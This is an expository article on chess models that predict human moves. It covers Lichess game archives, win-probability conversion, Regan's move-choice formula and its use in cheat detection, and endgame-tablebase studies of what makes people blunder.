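# Chess models that predict human moves, and what they show about human error and risk-taking

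## Best moves, human moves and the records that tell them apart

A human move model is a program that predicts which move a person will play in a given chess position. Researchers train such models on archives of human games, sometimes many millions of them, and often include the player's strength as an input. Chess engines such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero look for the strongest move instead, and the best engines have outplayed the best humans since about 2005. People often miss the strongest move, so a model that predicts people well has to predict many of their mistakes. Researchers therefore use human move models to study how and when people go wrong.

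Finding the best move and predicting a human's move can give very different answers, as one tournament game shows. Lichess, a free chess site that also publishes archives of games, prints the game as a sample record. Before the 24th move, Black was winning comfortably, by 3.55 pawns on Stockfish's count. Black thought for about four minutes, with more than half an hour still on the clock, and moved a rook to c8, onto the same file as White's queen on c6. Stockfish's best move was a rook to e4. The move to c8 cut Black's lead to 1.35 pawns, a queen move one turn later lost the rest, and the game ended in a draw.

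If a position comes up in many games, we can count the moves played there to see what most players do, which a single game can't show. ChessMonitor (2025), a site for analysing openings, examines a position from Eric Rosen's collected games. The most frequent move there, bishop to e2, is not on the engine's list of candidates. The engine's first choice, pawn to h3, is the second most frequent.

We can ask of any chess position which move is best, or which move a player of a given strength will make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) drew this contrast in similar words in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, which introduced Maia, a family of networks trained on human games. The answer to the second question depends a good deal on the player's strength. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,147,280 positions in which a later version of Maia predicts a serious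 mistake for the weakest players and the engine's best move for the strongest. These are a model's predictions for the same position at different ratings, not counts of what people played.

### What the archives hold

Lichess supplies most of the data in this field. By the end of June 2026, its main archive held 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess, in monthly files starting in January 2013, and was growing by roughly 90 million games a month. Each record lists the players' names and ratings, the date, the opening, the time allowed, the result and how the game ended (a player may run out of time, for example), followed by the moves. In one early record in Lichess' *standard chess games*, a tabular version of the archive, a player rated 1639 checkmates one rated 1403 on move 13. The winner gained 5 rating points and the loser dropped 8.

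Since April 2017 the records have also included the time left on the clock after each move, to the second, which lets researchers work out how long a player thought. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a model without access to the clock played better than humans did under severe time pressure, losing on average 14.9 hundredths of a pawn less per move. A model with access to the clock came within 1.4 hundredths of the human average.

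Games played face to face at tournaments form a much smaller archive. Lichess' *Rated Games Dataset* includes about 931,000, gathered from live broadcasts. A typical entry in Lichess' *tournament chess games* is the first game of the 2020 women's world championship match between Aleksandra Goryachkina (2578) and Ju Wenjun (2584), with clock times and an engine evaluation beside the moves. Older studies used other collections. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million from international tournaments.

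### Ratings, time controls and half-moves

A rating estimates a player's strength from past results. In the Elo system, the standard one for tournaments, a player rated D points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points a game, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. This expected score is 0.91 for a lead of 400 rating points and 0.64 for a lead of 100, the usual width of the rating bands into which researchers sort players. Anderson and colleagues note that most amateurs fall between 1000 and 2000. Only a handful of people are rated above 2800 at any time.

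Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, so newcomers' ratings move in large steps. In one early record, a player rated 1500 gained 222 points from one win, while the opponent lost 9. The average Lichess rating in 2020 was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer* that the exact numbers vary with the population and the rating system, so 1500 on Lichess and 1500 at tournaments need not mean the same strength. Even within Lichess, a player has a separate rating for each speed of play.

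A game's speed class depends on its time control. The notation 600+8 means that each player gets 600 seconds for the game and 8 more with every move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg list the Lichess classes as HyperBullet (30 seconds a player), Bullet (1 minute), Blitz (3 to 8 minutes), Rapid (8 to 15) and Classical (anything longer). The labels have changed over the years. A nine-minute game from December 2012 is labelled Classical in its record but would now be Rapid, so it is better to compare games across years by their time controls in seconds.

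Chess notation numbers moves in pairs, White's and Black's together. Researchers usually count each player's move separately, as a half-move, which some papers call a "ply". Many studies discard the start of each game because players know their openings by heart, so confusing the two units can change a data set. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's paper discards the first 10 plies, which is five moves by each player. The team's plain-language account, Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess*, says they discarded the first ten moves by each player, which is twice as many.

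### From centipawns to win probability

An engine searches possible continuations and scores the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +235 means that White's advantage is worth 2.35 pawns; in Lichess files, a minus sign means that Black is ahead. The score assumes strong play from both sides and leaves out strategic risk, which is how much a move's outcome depends on the opponent's reply.

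Centipawns are an awkward measure of error because their practical value depends on the state of the game. A player who is a queen ahead can drop a pawn and still win easily. Studies of error therefore often convert the score into a win probability. Jiao and colleagues use the Lichess formula, in which c is the score in centipawns from the side of the player to move:

W(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

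The curve is steep around zero and flattens out towards either end. Here is what a loss of 100 centipawns costs at three points along it:

| State of the game | Score before and after | Win probability before and after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 → −100 | 50.0% → 40.9% | 9.1 points |
| Clearly better | +300 → +200 | 75.1% → 67.6% | 7.5 points |
| Won | +800 → +700 | 95.0% → 92.9% | 2.1 points |

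The same slip lowers the estimated chance of winning more than four times as much in the even position as in the won one. The formula's output is closer to an expected score than to the chance of an outright win, since it assigns one half to a level position and many level positions end in draws. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built a lookup table instead. They rounded each evaluation to the nearest 10 centipawns and took the share of players who went on to win from there.

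On the Lichess curve, Black's rook move to c8 in the tournament game cut the win probability from 78.7% to 62.2%, and the queen move a turn later cut it from 61.0% to 50%. Lichess labels the rook move a blunder and the queen move a mistake. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a loss of 10 percentage points as a blunder, which would include both moves, but the queen move loses only 11 points and might have fallen below the threshold on their own table. This makes blunder rates from different studies hard to compare.

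### How a network learns move probabilities

Most of the newer human move models are neural networks. The network receives the position as a set of numbers, often with the players' ratings attached, and produces a score for every move. Monroe and colleagues' design gives one score to each pair of squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it lands on, and treats pawn promotions as a special case. The program discards illegal moves and rescales the remaining scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

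At the start of training, these probabilities are useless. The training program takes a position from a human game, looks up the probability p that the network gave to the move the person played, and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, equal to −ln p. The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave that move a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. The program then slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over millions of positions. The procedure doesn't reward good chess, so a network that gives a high probability to a blunder gets a low penalty if the person played that blunder.

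Cross-entropy pushes a network towards the frequencies with which people choose moves, as the first move of the game shows. According to Chessiverse's *Move Trends by Rating*, beginners on Lichess advance the king's pawn two squares (1.e4) in 66% of games, and players rated 2500 do so in 45%. The same advance with the queen's pawn (1.d4) rises from 20% to 35%. Suppose a network has to predict the 2500-rated players' first move and treats all the remaining moves, about 20% of games, as one option. Its average penalty is lowest, at 1.05, when it predicts 45%, 35% and 20%. If it assigns 90% to 1.e4 and 5% to each of the other two options, the average penalty rises to about 1.70.

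Such counting works only near the start of a game. Microsoft Research notes that the vast majority of positions in real games occur only once, so for most positions there is no frequency to look up. The network has to apply what it has learned from similar positions. Its probabilities also have to account for different people choosing different moves in the same position, and for the same person possibly choosing differently the second time.

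A program can use these probabilities to choose a move by playing the most likely one or by drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. For the 2500-rated players, the most likely first move is 1.e4, so a program that always plays the most likely move would open every game that way and match the human choice 45% of the time. A program that draws its moves would match only about a third of the time, but over many games it would open with the queen's pawn as often as people do. The usual test of these models is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the most likely move is the one the person played, and the first program scores higher on it. For studying how often people err, the spread of probabilities across moves matters more than which move is most likely.

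### Why chess suits the study of error, and where the data fall short

Psychologists studied chess decisions long before these archives existed, mostly in small laboratory experiments using positions with a known answer. Anderson and colleagues wanted known answers too, but for a vast number of real decisions on a task that is hard even for experts. Chess is one of the few human activities that come close to providing all of this. The archives record each move and much of its context (the position, the player's rating, the time left), and an engine far stronger than any human can grade the move afterwards.

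The grade is only nearly objective, however. Lichess publishes several Stockfish analyses of one sample position. In the deepest, White is 311 centipawns ahead and the best move is a bishop move. In a shallower one, which still covered about 162 million positions, White is 190 centipawns ahead and the best move is a pawn move. On the Lichess curve, these two evaluations differ by 9 percentage points, almost enough to count as a blunder. Anderson and colleagues also point out that an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the lower-ranked move an error. They studied only endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely.

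Engine evaluations are also scarce. Only about 6% of the online games in the archive have them, largely because someone has to request the analysis, and games that a player wanted to study may differ from the rest. Researchers can run the engine themselves, as Jiao and colleagues did where the archive had no evaluation, but doing so for billions of games takes too much computing.

The players in these records are people who chose to play rated games on a free website, mostly with a few minutes on the clock, and someone who plays fifty games a day is counted fifty times. Most games come from the middle of the rating range, so Monroe and colleagues resampled theirs to give every level equal weight in training. They also removed moves made after a player first fell below 30 seconds, a common filter, and a model trained that way has few examples of time scrambles to learn from. The records never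 show what a player intended, so a slip of the mouse can't be told apart from a miscalculation.

Lichess marks the accounts of programs that play openly, but people who secretly copy an engine's moves are harder to identify because their games look like excellent human play. Enough of these games would make people seem more accurate than they are. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point to Lichess's measures against cheats and call the archive "virtually entirely composed of genuine human games". That seems plausible for most purposes, but they don't estimate how many cheats escape detection.

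Lichess also lists known faults in its data, so researchers can leave out the affected months. Some games from March 2021 have the wrong result because a database failed after a fire at a data centre. Many evaluations from December 2016 may be incorrect. Before March 2016, and again in June 2020, some people were able to play rated games against themselves.

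## Regan's formula for move choice, and larger errors when ahead or behind

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, developed a widely used model of human move choice with Guy Haworth of the University of Reading. The model takes an engine's evaluations of the legal moves and two numbers that describe the player, and gives each move a probability. It uses no neural network and has almost no built-in chess knowledge. FIDE, the world chess federation, uses Regan's system to examine suspected cheats. Regan has also used the data behind it to argue that chess players perceive value much as shoppers perceive prices.

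### From evaluations to probabilities

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, start from how much worse each move is than the best one. They don't use the raw loss in centipawns, because players lose more centipawns per move when either side is ahead. Instead they shrink the loss according to how far the position is from equality. If v₀ is the value of the best move in pawns and vᵢ the value of another move, the scaled loss is

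δᵢ = ∫ dz / (1 + |z|), taken from vᵢ to v₀

Losing a pawn from a level position gives a scaled loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Losing a pawn from two pawns ahead gives ln(3/2), or 0.41. The formula then turns the scaled loss into a number between 0 and 1, using the player's two parameters s and c:

yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

Regan and Haworth call s the sensitivity. A player with a small s reacts to small differences between moves. They call c the consistency, and it governs how sharply yᵢ falls once the loss is larger than s, so a player with a high c makes fewer big mistakes. The probabilities follow from two conditions:

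pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), and all the probabilities add up to 1

Here p₀ is the probability of the best move. Dividing each yᵢ by the sum of all the yᵢ is simpler, but the power rule fitted human games better.

Suppose a level position offers three moves, worth 0.00, −0.20 and −1.00. Regan and Haworth's fitted values are s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for players rated 1600, and s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for players rated 2700. The second move has a scaled loss of 0.182. For the 1600 player, dividing that by s gives 1.085, raising the result to the power c gives 1.036, and e^1.036 is 2.82. The second move's probability is therefore p₀^2.82, where p₀ is the probability of the best move. The same steps give p₀^6.39 for the third move. The three probabilities add up to 1 when p₀ is 0.646.

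| Value of move | Scaled loss | Player rated 1600 | Player rated 2700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 64.6% | 74.3% |
| −0.20 | 0.182 | 29.2% | 25.5% |
| −1.00 | 0.693 | 6.1% | 0.2% |

The two players differ most on the bad move, which the weaker one plays nearly thirty times as often. If the moves are worth 2.00, 1.80 and 1.00 instead, the losses in centipawns are the same, but the best move's probability drops to 57% for the weaker player and 65% for the stronger.

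### Fitting the formula to tournament games

Regan and Haworth collected more than 6,000 tournament games in which both players were rated within about 10 points of the same multiple of 100, from 1600 to 2700, with slightly wider margins at the lower levels. The engine Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 moves in each position, which took six to eight hours of processor time per game. Regan and Haworth left out the first eight moves by each player, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

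Regan and Haworth tried the obvious way to fit s and c, which is to make the moves people played as probable as possible. The neural networks learn the same way. The fitted formula was far off on how often players choose the engine's first move and on how large their average error is. With so much data, this method should have worked if the formula were exactly right, so the failure suggests that the formula is only an approximation.

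They compared percentiles instead. The probabilities for one position can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with the best move first. If the model is right, the move played should fall in the first 30% of the line in 30% of positions, and the same should hold for any other percentage. A program searched for the values of s and c that came closest to this.

The fitted model predicts that players rated 2700 will choose the engine's first move 56.2% of the time, and they did so 56.3% of the time. For players rated 1600, it predicts 44.0% and the actual figure is 42.9%. The model overestimates this rate in 21 of the 22 sets of games, by at most 1.5 percentage points. Regan and Haworth fitted the model to these same games, so the agreement doesn't show how well it predicts moves in new ones. The parameters for a given rating hardly changed between the late 1970s and the late 2000s, so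 Regan and Haworth conclude that ratings had not inflated.

### Judging whether someone played too much like an engine

Regan began this work during the 2006 world championship match, when the team of Vladimir Kramnik's opponent published figures on how often Kramnik's moves had matched those of the engine Fritz 9, and presented them as evidence of cheating. Such figures mean little by themselves, because any strong player will match the engine when a position has only one reasonable move. An investigator also needs to know how many matches to expect from an honest player in the positions that were played.

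Regan's model supplies that number. For each position it gives a probability rᵢ that a player of a given rating picks the engine's first move. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) sets out the test, in which M is the number of matches the player actually made:

z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

If each of 200 positions has an rᵢ of one half, we expect 100 matches, with a standard deviation of about 7. A player who matches 129 times gets a z-score of 4.1, just above the threshold of about 4 at which the system raises a flag. *Doing Science Faithfully* (Regan, 2026) describes the current version, which runs similar tests on two more quantities. One is the number of matches when moves that tie with the engine's first choice are included, and the other is the average scaled loss.

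The test treats each move as a separate decision, although players often follow a plan for several moves. Regan corrects for this afterwards by treating the sample as smaller than it is, which lowers the z-scores.

Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* describes Borislav Ivanov, a player rated barely 2200 who beat four grandmasters at a tournament in Croatia in December 2012. Regan calculated a z-score of 5.09, which an honest player would reach less than once in five million tries. Ivanov later refused to let officials search his shoes, and the Bulgarian federation suspended him for four months.

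These odds describe how rarely honest play produces such a score, not the probability that a player is innocent. In a tournament with a thousand honest players, there is about a 74% chance that at least one has a z-score of 3 or more, if the scores follow the normal curve. Regan therefore proposed that statistics alone should be enough only for a score above 5, or for several scores slightly below that, and that other cases also need physical or behavioural evidence. The test is also weak at detecting players who rarely consult an engine. Regan told Goldowsky that a single engine-assisted move is "almost uncatchable using my regular methods".

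### Errors when ahead and behind

The scaling in the formula comes from a pattern in human games. *Daniel Kahneman, 1934–2024* (2024), a blog post by Regan, gives figures from several thousand games by players rated near 2200, evaluated by Stockfish 7. Their average move loses 0.1 pawns in even positions, 0.2 when they are 1.1 pawns ahead, and 0.3 when they are 1.1 pawns behind. The average loss grows roughly linearly with the size of the advantage or deficit, and much the same is true of players rated near 1400 and 2600.

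Regan, Macieja and Haworth report in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that the average error almost doubles when a player is a little over half a pawn ahead, and usually more than doubles when a player is that far behind. Regan and Haworth had expected larger errors only beyond an advantage of a pawn, where players might relax or gamble, but they found the effect all the way down to equality. The three researchers doubt that strong masters play only half as well in positions this close to equal, and suggest that people perceive differences in value relative to the overall advantage.

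Regan links this to work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people frame choices. Many people say they would drive across town to save $10 on a $20 clock radio but not to save $10 on a $1,000 television. Regan compares an edge of 0.2 pawns to having $20 at stake, and an edge of two pawns to having $200 at stake. Chess would make a good test of the idea because tournament players make real decisions, while the shopping answers come from hypothetical questions. Regan adds that further work is needed to show that the two effects are the same.

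#### Do centipawns overstate the losses?

Another explanation is that centipawns are the wrong unit. Since a pawn counts for less in a won game, players could lose more centipawns per move without giving up any more of their expected score. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) discuss a related argument by L. Stedile that players rationally take more risks where an error affects the result less, and the engine counts the riskier moves as errors.

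We can estimate roughly how much of the increase comes from measuring errors in pawns by converting them to expected score. Regan, Biswas and Zhou fitted a curve that converts Stockfish evaluations into expected scores in tournament games. On their curve, the average errors of the players rated near 2200 lower their expected score by 1.9 percentage points in even positions, 3.3 points when they are 1.1 pawns ahead and 4.5 points when they are 1.1 pawns behind. These differences are smaller than when errors are measured in pawns, but most of the increase remains. On the flatter Lichess curve, the differences hardly shrink.

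This is only a rough check, since the curve comes from mostly stronger players and a different version of Stockfish, and an average error mixes many small slips with a few blunders. But even if all the error came from three-pawn blunders, players who are behind would still give up about 1.9 times as much as in even positions. I therefore expect the unit to matter a lot when a player is eight pawns ahead, but it can't account for most of what happens within about a pawn of equality.

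Regan, Biswas and Zhou tested Stedile's argument on games between mismatched opponents. On Stockfish's scale, being rated 150 points higher makes up for a disadvantage of more than a pawn. If players avoid risk where the result is most sensitive to errors, the evaluation at which their average error is smallest should shift by about a pawn, in opposite directions against weaker and stronger opponents, but it stayed at zero in both cases.

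They also looked at games between engines, whose average error hardly changed when they were ahead. They take both results as support for the perception account. The engine comparison seems like weaker support to me, because an engine picks moves to keep its evaluation high, whereas a person who is winning may give up half a pawn for a simpler position. The measured error is the same whether the player missed the difference or noticed it and accepted it.

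#### A jump at zero

Part of the pattern probably comes from the engines that grade the moves. In *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (2016), Regan examined over 1.15 million positions and counted the moves that lost at least 1.5 pawns. Players made fewer than half as many of these errors when they were a tiny fraction of a pawn ahead as when they were equally far behind. Players rated 2600 and above made them six times as often when slightly behind as when slightly ahead.

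It is hard to think of a psychological reason why being 0.1 pawns behind should upset the best players most. Regan instead points to the engines, which give a value of exactly 0.00 to many complicated positions in which both sides have to repeat moves. When a player who is slightly ahead makes a mistake, the evaluation often drops only to 0.00, so the measured error is small. There is no such limit on the drop for a player already at zero or below. Regan predicts that games without repetition, or with very few draws, will not show this jump in error.

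The test with mismatched players doesn't rule out an artefact tied to the value 0.00 as a partial cause, because such an artefact would also stay at 0.00 when the opponents' ratings change. Regan also suggests that engine evaluations may vary more in unbalanced positions, which would raise the measured error there. It is well established that human moves, as graded by engines, have larger errors in unbalanced positions, but I don't think these data show that perception causes the increase.

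### What engine values leave out

The formula gives the same probabilities to any two positions whose moves have the same values, whether a bad move loses to an obvious capture or to a quiet reply ten moves deep. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), another of Regan's posts, includes an opening position where White can recapture a pawn with a pawn, a knight or a bishop. The formula, fitted to players rated about 2050, gives these moves probabilities of 58%, 14% and 10%. In 155 recorded games, 151 players took with the pawn, four with the knight and none with the bishop. Stockfish rates the bishop move only 0.13 pawns below the knight move, but players know that it lets Black trade a knight for that bishop, which they usually want to avoid. Some of them were playing from memory, so the example probably makes the formula look worse than it is.

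A more basic limit is that the formula always gives the engine's best move the highest probability, whatever the player's rating. It therefore can't predict moves correctly more often than people play the best move, which by Regan's figures is under 40% of the time for beginners and at most 60% for the world's best players. The formula can estimate how often a player will make a mistake, but it is little help in predicting which one.

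Regan tried to fix this with a third parameter, h. The higher a player's h, the more likely they are to fall for moves that look good early in an engine's search but bad later in it. The new version sometimes correctly predicted a mistake, and it fitted the overall frequencies of first, second and third choices much more closely. But it gave almost no probability to a rook move that 94 of 911 players had chosen. Regan compares this to timing runners with a box of stopped watches, whose readings can match the overall spread of the runners' times even though no watch timed a runner.

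The 2026 version still includes h. Regan now also checks its probabilities with a method the statistician David Spiegelhalter devised for medical predictions, and finds that the relative error, on a logarithmic scale, is mostly within 5%. But even a model with accurate probabilities can fail to account for what makes a position hard for people. Regan and colleagues found that at the same evaluation, people score 2 to 3 percentage points lower when it is their turn than when it is their opponent's. This is probably because the player to move has the first chance to blunder, and the gap disappears in games between engines.

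## Skill, time and difficulty in solved endgames: the 2016 study of human error

Anderson and colleagues wanted to measure what makes a position hard. They compared a low rating, a shortage of time and the position itself as possible causes of mistakes, and the position mattered most by a wide margin. Because they used only solved endgames, they could grade moves by exact results instead of an engine's estimates.

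### Grading moves with a tablebase

An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with a small number of pieces, assuming that neither side makes another mistake. Programs build it backwards from checkmate. A position is lost for the side to move if that side is checkmated or if all its moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. It is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. The program applies these rules repeatedly until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Anderson and colleagues used tablebases for up to six pieces, counting kings and pawns. Seven-piece tablebases already existed, but they took up more than a hundred terabytes.

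A blunder in this study is a move that worsens the result a player could have forced, turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. This definition needs no centipawn threshold and avoids the odd behaviour of engine scores around 0.00. It is rather coarse, though, because all moves that keep a draw count as equally good, even if one sets the opponent a much harder problem than the others.

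The 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) contained 24.6 million usable decisions in positions with six pieces or fewer, and the million tournament games contained another 880,000. Anderson and colleagues left out positions where no blunder was possible, including all lost positions, since no move can make them worse. If a position was repeated in a game, they used only its first appearance.

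### Blunder potential

The study's main measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is

β = b / n

This is also the chance that someone who picks a move at random will blunder.

Suppose White has a king on c5 and a pawn on b6, Black has only a king on c8, and it is White's turn. White has eight legal moves. Moving the king to c6 wins, because Black's king has to step aside, letting the pawn advance and become a queen. Pushing the pawn at once lets Black capture it. Each of the other six king moves lets Black's king reach b7, where it blocks the pawn and secures a draw. Seven of the eight moves are therefore blunders, and the blunder potential is 7/8, or 0.875.

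People do much better than random, of course. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple rule roughly describes how much better. Suppose that each sound move is c times as likely as each blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

γ = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit is a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. In the example, the one winning move has a weight of 15 for an amateur and the seven blunders have a weight of 1 each, so the chance of a blunder is 7/22, or 32%. The rule gives these error rates at three levels of difficulty:

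| Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.875 | 31.8% | 6.5% |

In these endgames, the error rate kept rising with the number of blunders available. That wasn't obvious in advance, because a position with only one sound move can be very easy, for example when there is only one way to recapture a piece. Among positions with a single sound move, the error rate was higher when there were more legal moves in total.

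### What a higher rating and more time are worth

In both sets of games, the average blunder rate falls smoothly as player rating rises. A higher rating reduces the error rate by about the same proportion at every level of blunder potential, so the reduction in percentage points is largest in dangerous positions, where errors are more common.

A modest change in a position's difficulty affects the blunder rate more than a large difference in rating. Among FICS players rated 1200 to 1800, even the weakest blundered less often at a given blunder potential than the strongest did when it was 0.2 higher. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

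To study the effect of time, Anderson and colleagues used FICS games in which each player had three minutes for the whole game. The error rate was nearly flat as long as a player had more than about 10 seconds left, and rose steeply below that. With 10 seconds left, it ranged from about 5% to 7.5% depending on the player's rating. With almost no time left, the advantage of skill nearly disappeared, and the error rate was close to 11% for everyone.

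The difficulty of the position also mattered more than the time left. Players rated between 1500 and 1599 blundered less often with 8 to 12 seconds left than they did with over a minute left in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher. In a more extreme comparison by Anderson and colleagues, players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4 made fewer blunders than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8. Extra time reduced the error rate by a larger proportion for stronger players, and by a smaller proportion in positions with a high blunder potential.

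Among players with at least 20 seconds left on the clock, 4% of nearly instant moves were blunders, compared with more than 8% of moves that took over three seconds. Anderson and colleagues suggest that players slow down when they notice they are unsure, but that the extra seconds don't fully make up for the difficulty. Thinking longer therefore probably doesn't make people play worse. The pattern also held among moves in the same position, so it doesn't arise only because hard positions take longer. One player may find a position harder than another does.

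### Which of them predicts a blunder?

Anderson and colleagues then trained decision trees, which make predictions by applying a series of simple tests to the data, to predict whether a player would blunder. They used 600,000 decisions from the 320,000 most common positions on FICS. Half of the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information available to the model | Accuracy |
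|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| All measures of difficulty, ratings and time left | 75% |

Adding ratings and time did not improve the model's accuracy once it had the measures of difficulty. The result was similar for the tournament games, where difficulty alone gave 77% accuracy, though these games had no clock times to test.

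The full set of difficulty measures extends one move further than blunder potential. It includes the share of the opponent's replies that would be blunders, calculated separately for replies to sound moves and replies to blunders, because a mistake might be harder to notice if the opponent could easily fail to punish it. Among positions with the same number of legal moves and the same number of blunders, these extra measures alone predicted blunders with 70% accuracy, and adding ratings and time raised it only to 71%. As expected, blunders were more common when they were hard to punish in positions with one sound move, but they were less common when hard to punish in positions with only one possible blunder. Anderson and colleagues leave this reversal as an open question.

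Chess players predicted the blunders less accurately than the model did. In an online quiz, 720 people looked at pairs of positions from real games, with the ratings and clock times, and guessed in which one White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, and the model 79% on the same task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, since the model's blunder potential came from a tablebase, while the people had to work out the good moves themselves.

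An accuracy of 75% would also be less impressive in ordinary play, where far fewer than half of moves are blunders. Suppose that 5% of moves are blunders and the model is right 75% of the time on both blunders and sound moves. Only about 14% of the moves it flags as blunders would then be blunders.

Skill matters despite the low figure for ratings. A player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200, but that advantage builds up over many moves and is small on any single move. The comparison also depends on how much each factor varies in the data. Blunder potential covers nearly its whole possible range, while most of the amateurs fall within a few hundred rating points of each other. When Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed, using the 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, the player's rating predicted blunders with an average accuracy of 62%, compared with 54%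 for the clock times and 63% for the two together.

### Positions where stronger players do worse

Some endgame positions came up thousands of times on FICS, so Anderson and colleagues could plot error rate against rating for individual positions. In some positions the error rate fell as ratings rose, and in several it hardly changed. In several others, which they call skill-anomalous, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

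Vermont Chess News' *Data Mining Reveals the Crucial Factors That Determine When People Make Blunders* (2016) lists the position with White's king on c5 and two other skill-anomalous positions from the study. In all three, White has a king and a sixth-rank pawn against a lone black king on the back rank. The blog calls the stronger players grandmasters, but they were online amateurs.

Anderson and colleagues considered whether the stronger players might be giving up the win on purpose, which makes little sense when White has a forced win and nothing to gain from a draw. They also checked whether stronger players were moving too fast. The pattern remained when they kept only players who had at least 10 seconds left and had spent more than 0.735 seconds on the move. This check is fairly weak, because someone who spends a second on a move may still be playing almost automatically.

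Anderson and colleagues compare the effect to the way children learn the past tense in English. Children first say "spoke", then "speaked" once they learn the rule about adding "-ed", and later "spoke" again. Chess players might likewise learn a rule that misleads them in a few positions, and learn the exceptions later. The researchers expect even stronger players would get these positions right, but they had too few games by such players to check.

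A rule could mislead a player in the example. If Black's king stood on b8 instead of c8, the position would be a draw whatever White did. A player who has learned that such endings are usually drawn might not notice that Black's king is on the wrong square, while a less experienced player might just move White's king up beside the pawn. This is only a guess, and knowing which wrong moves the stronger players chose would help test it.

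Positions in which error rises with rating count against treating error as random noise that shrinks with skill. In Regan and Haworth's formula, serious mistakes become less likely in every position as ratings rise. The same is true of the rule with the weight c, since raising c lowers the error rate everywhere. To predict the opposite, a model has to allow players of different strengths to favour different moves. But the study doesn't estimate how common these positions are, and noise that shrinks with skill still describes the overall averages well.

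Error rates also varied with the opponent's last move, although that move almost never affects which moves are good. Anderson and colleagues compared the error rates in the same position after the two most common preceding moves. The rates differed by at least 5 percentage points in more than 10% of frequent positions, and by at least 20 points in more than 1%. The earlier play may have drawn the player's attention to the wrong part of the board. Players who faced one of the two moves may also have already understood the position less well, in which case the last move didn't cause the errors.

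### From six pieces to a full board

Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, found the same link between blunder potential and error in a much larger study of endgames, covering about 227 million moves by nearly a quarter of a million experienced players on Lichess. They found that mistakes become more common as the share of winning moves falls. Once they accounted for the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves, the total number of legal moves made almost no difference.

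The study also found two influences on players' choices that blunder potential leaves out. One is how tempting the bad moves are. In a won position, replacing a losing move with a drawing one leaves the number of possible blunders unchanged, but it raised the frequency of mistakes by 0.84 percentage points, or 14%. The other is how far ahead a player has to look. Players were 10% to 24% less likely to choose a winning move if it took one more move by each side to reach checkmate. Masters and other titled players did much better than the rest only when even the quickest win was long.

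The second finding could mean that long wins are hard to recognise, or that players see them and prefer something else. An experiment in *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) supports the first explanation. Nearly 4,000 chess players judged whether endgame moves were winning, drawing or losing. They were less accurate when the checkmate was further away and when the opponent had more possible replies.

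All of this evidence comes from endgames with at most six pieces. There is no tablebase for fuller boards, so researchers have to use an engine. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) counts a decision as good if the player chose the engine's best move, and measures difficulty by how many positions the engine had to search to look 24 moves ahead. This method works in any position, but it counts a different but equally good move as a failure.

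The choice of measure can reverse which positions look difficult. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) measures the complexity of the engine's best line by its entropy, which is low when the moves are forced and high when there are several good alternatives. Most players except experts struggle with high-entropy lines. By blunder potential, however, a position with several good moves is safer than one with a single sound move. The two results can both hold, because having several good moves makes it harder to find the engine's top move but easier to avoid a blunder.

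Blunder potential would probably be less informative on a full board. Many legal moves give away a piece, but few players consider them, so a position can be easy even if a high share of its moves are blunders. The broader finding that the position matters a great deal seems more likely to hold on a full board. The networks that researchers trained in 2020 to predict blunders, and a later measure of difficulty learned from grandmaster games, both work with full boards.

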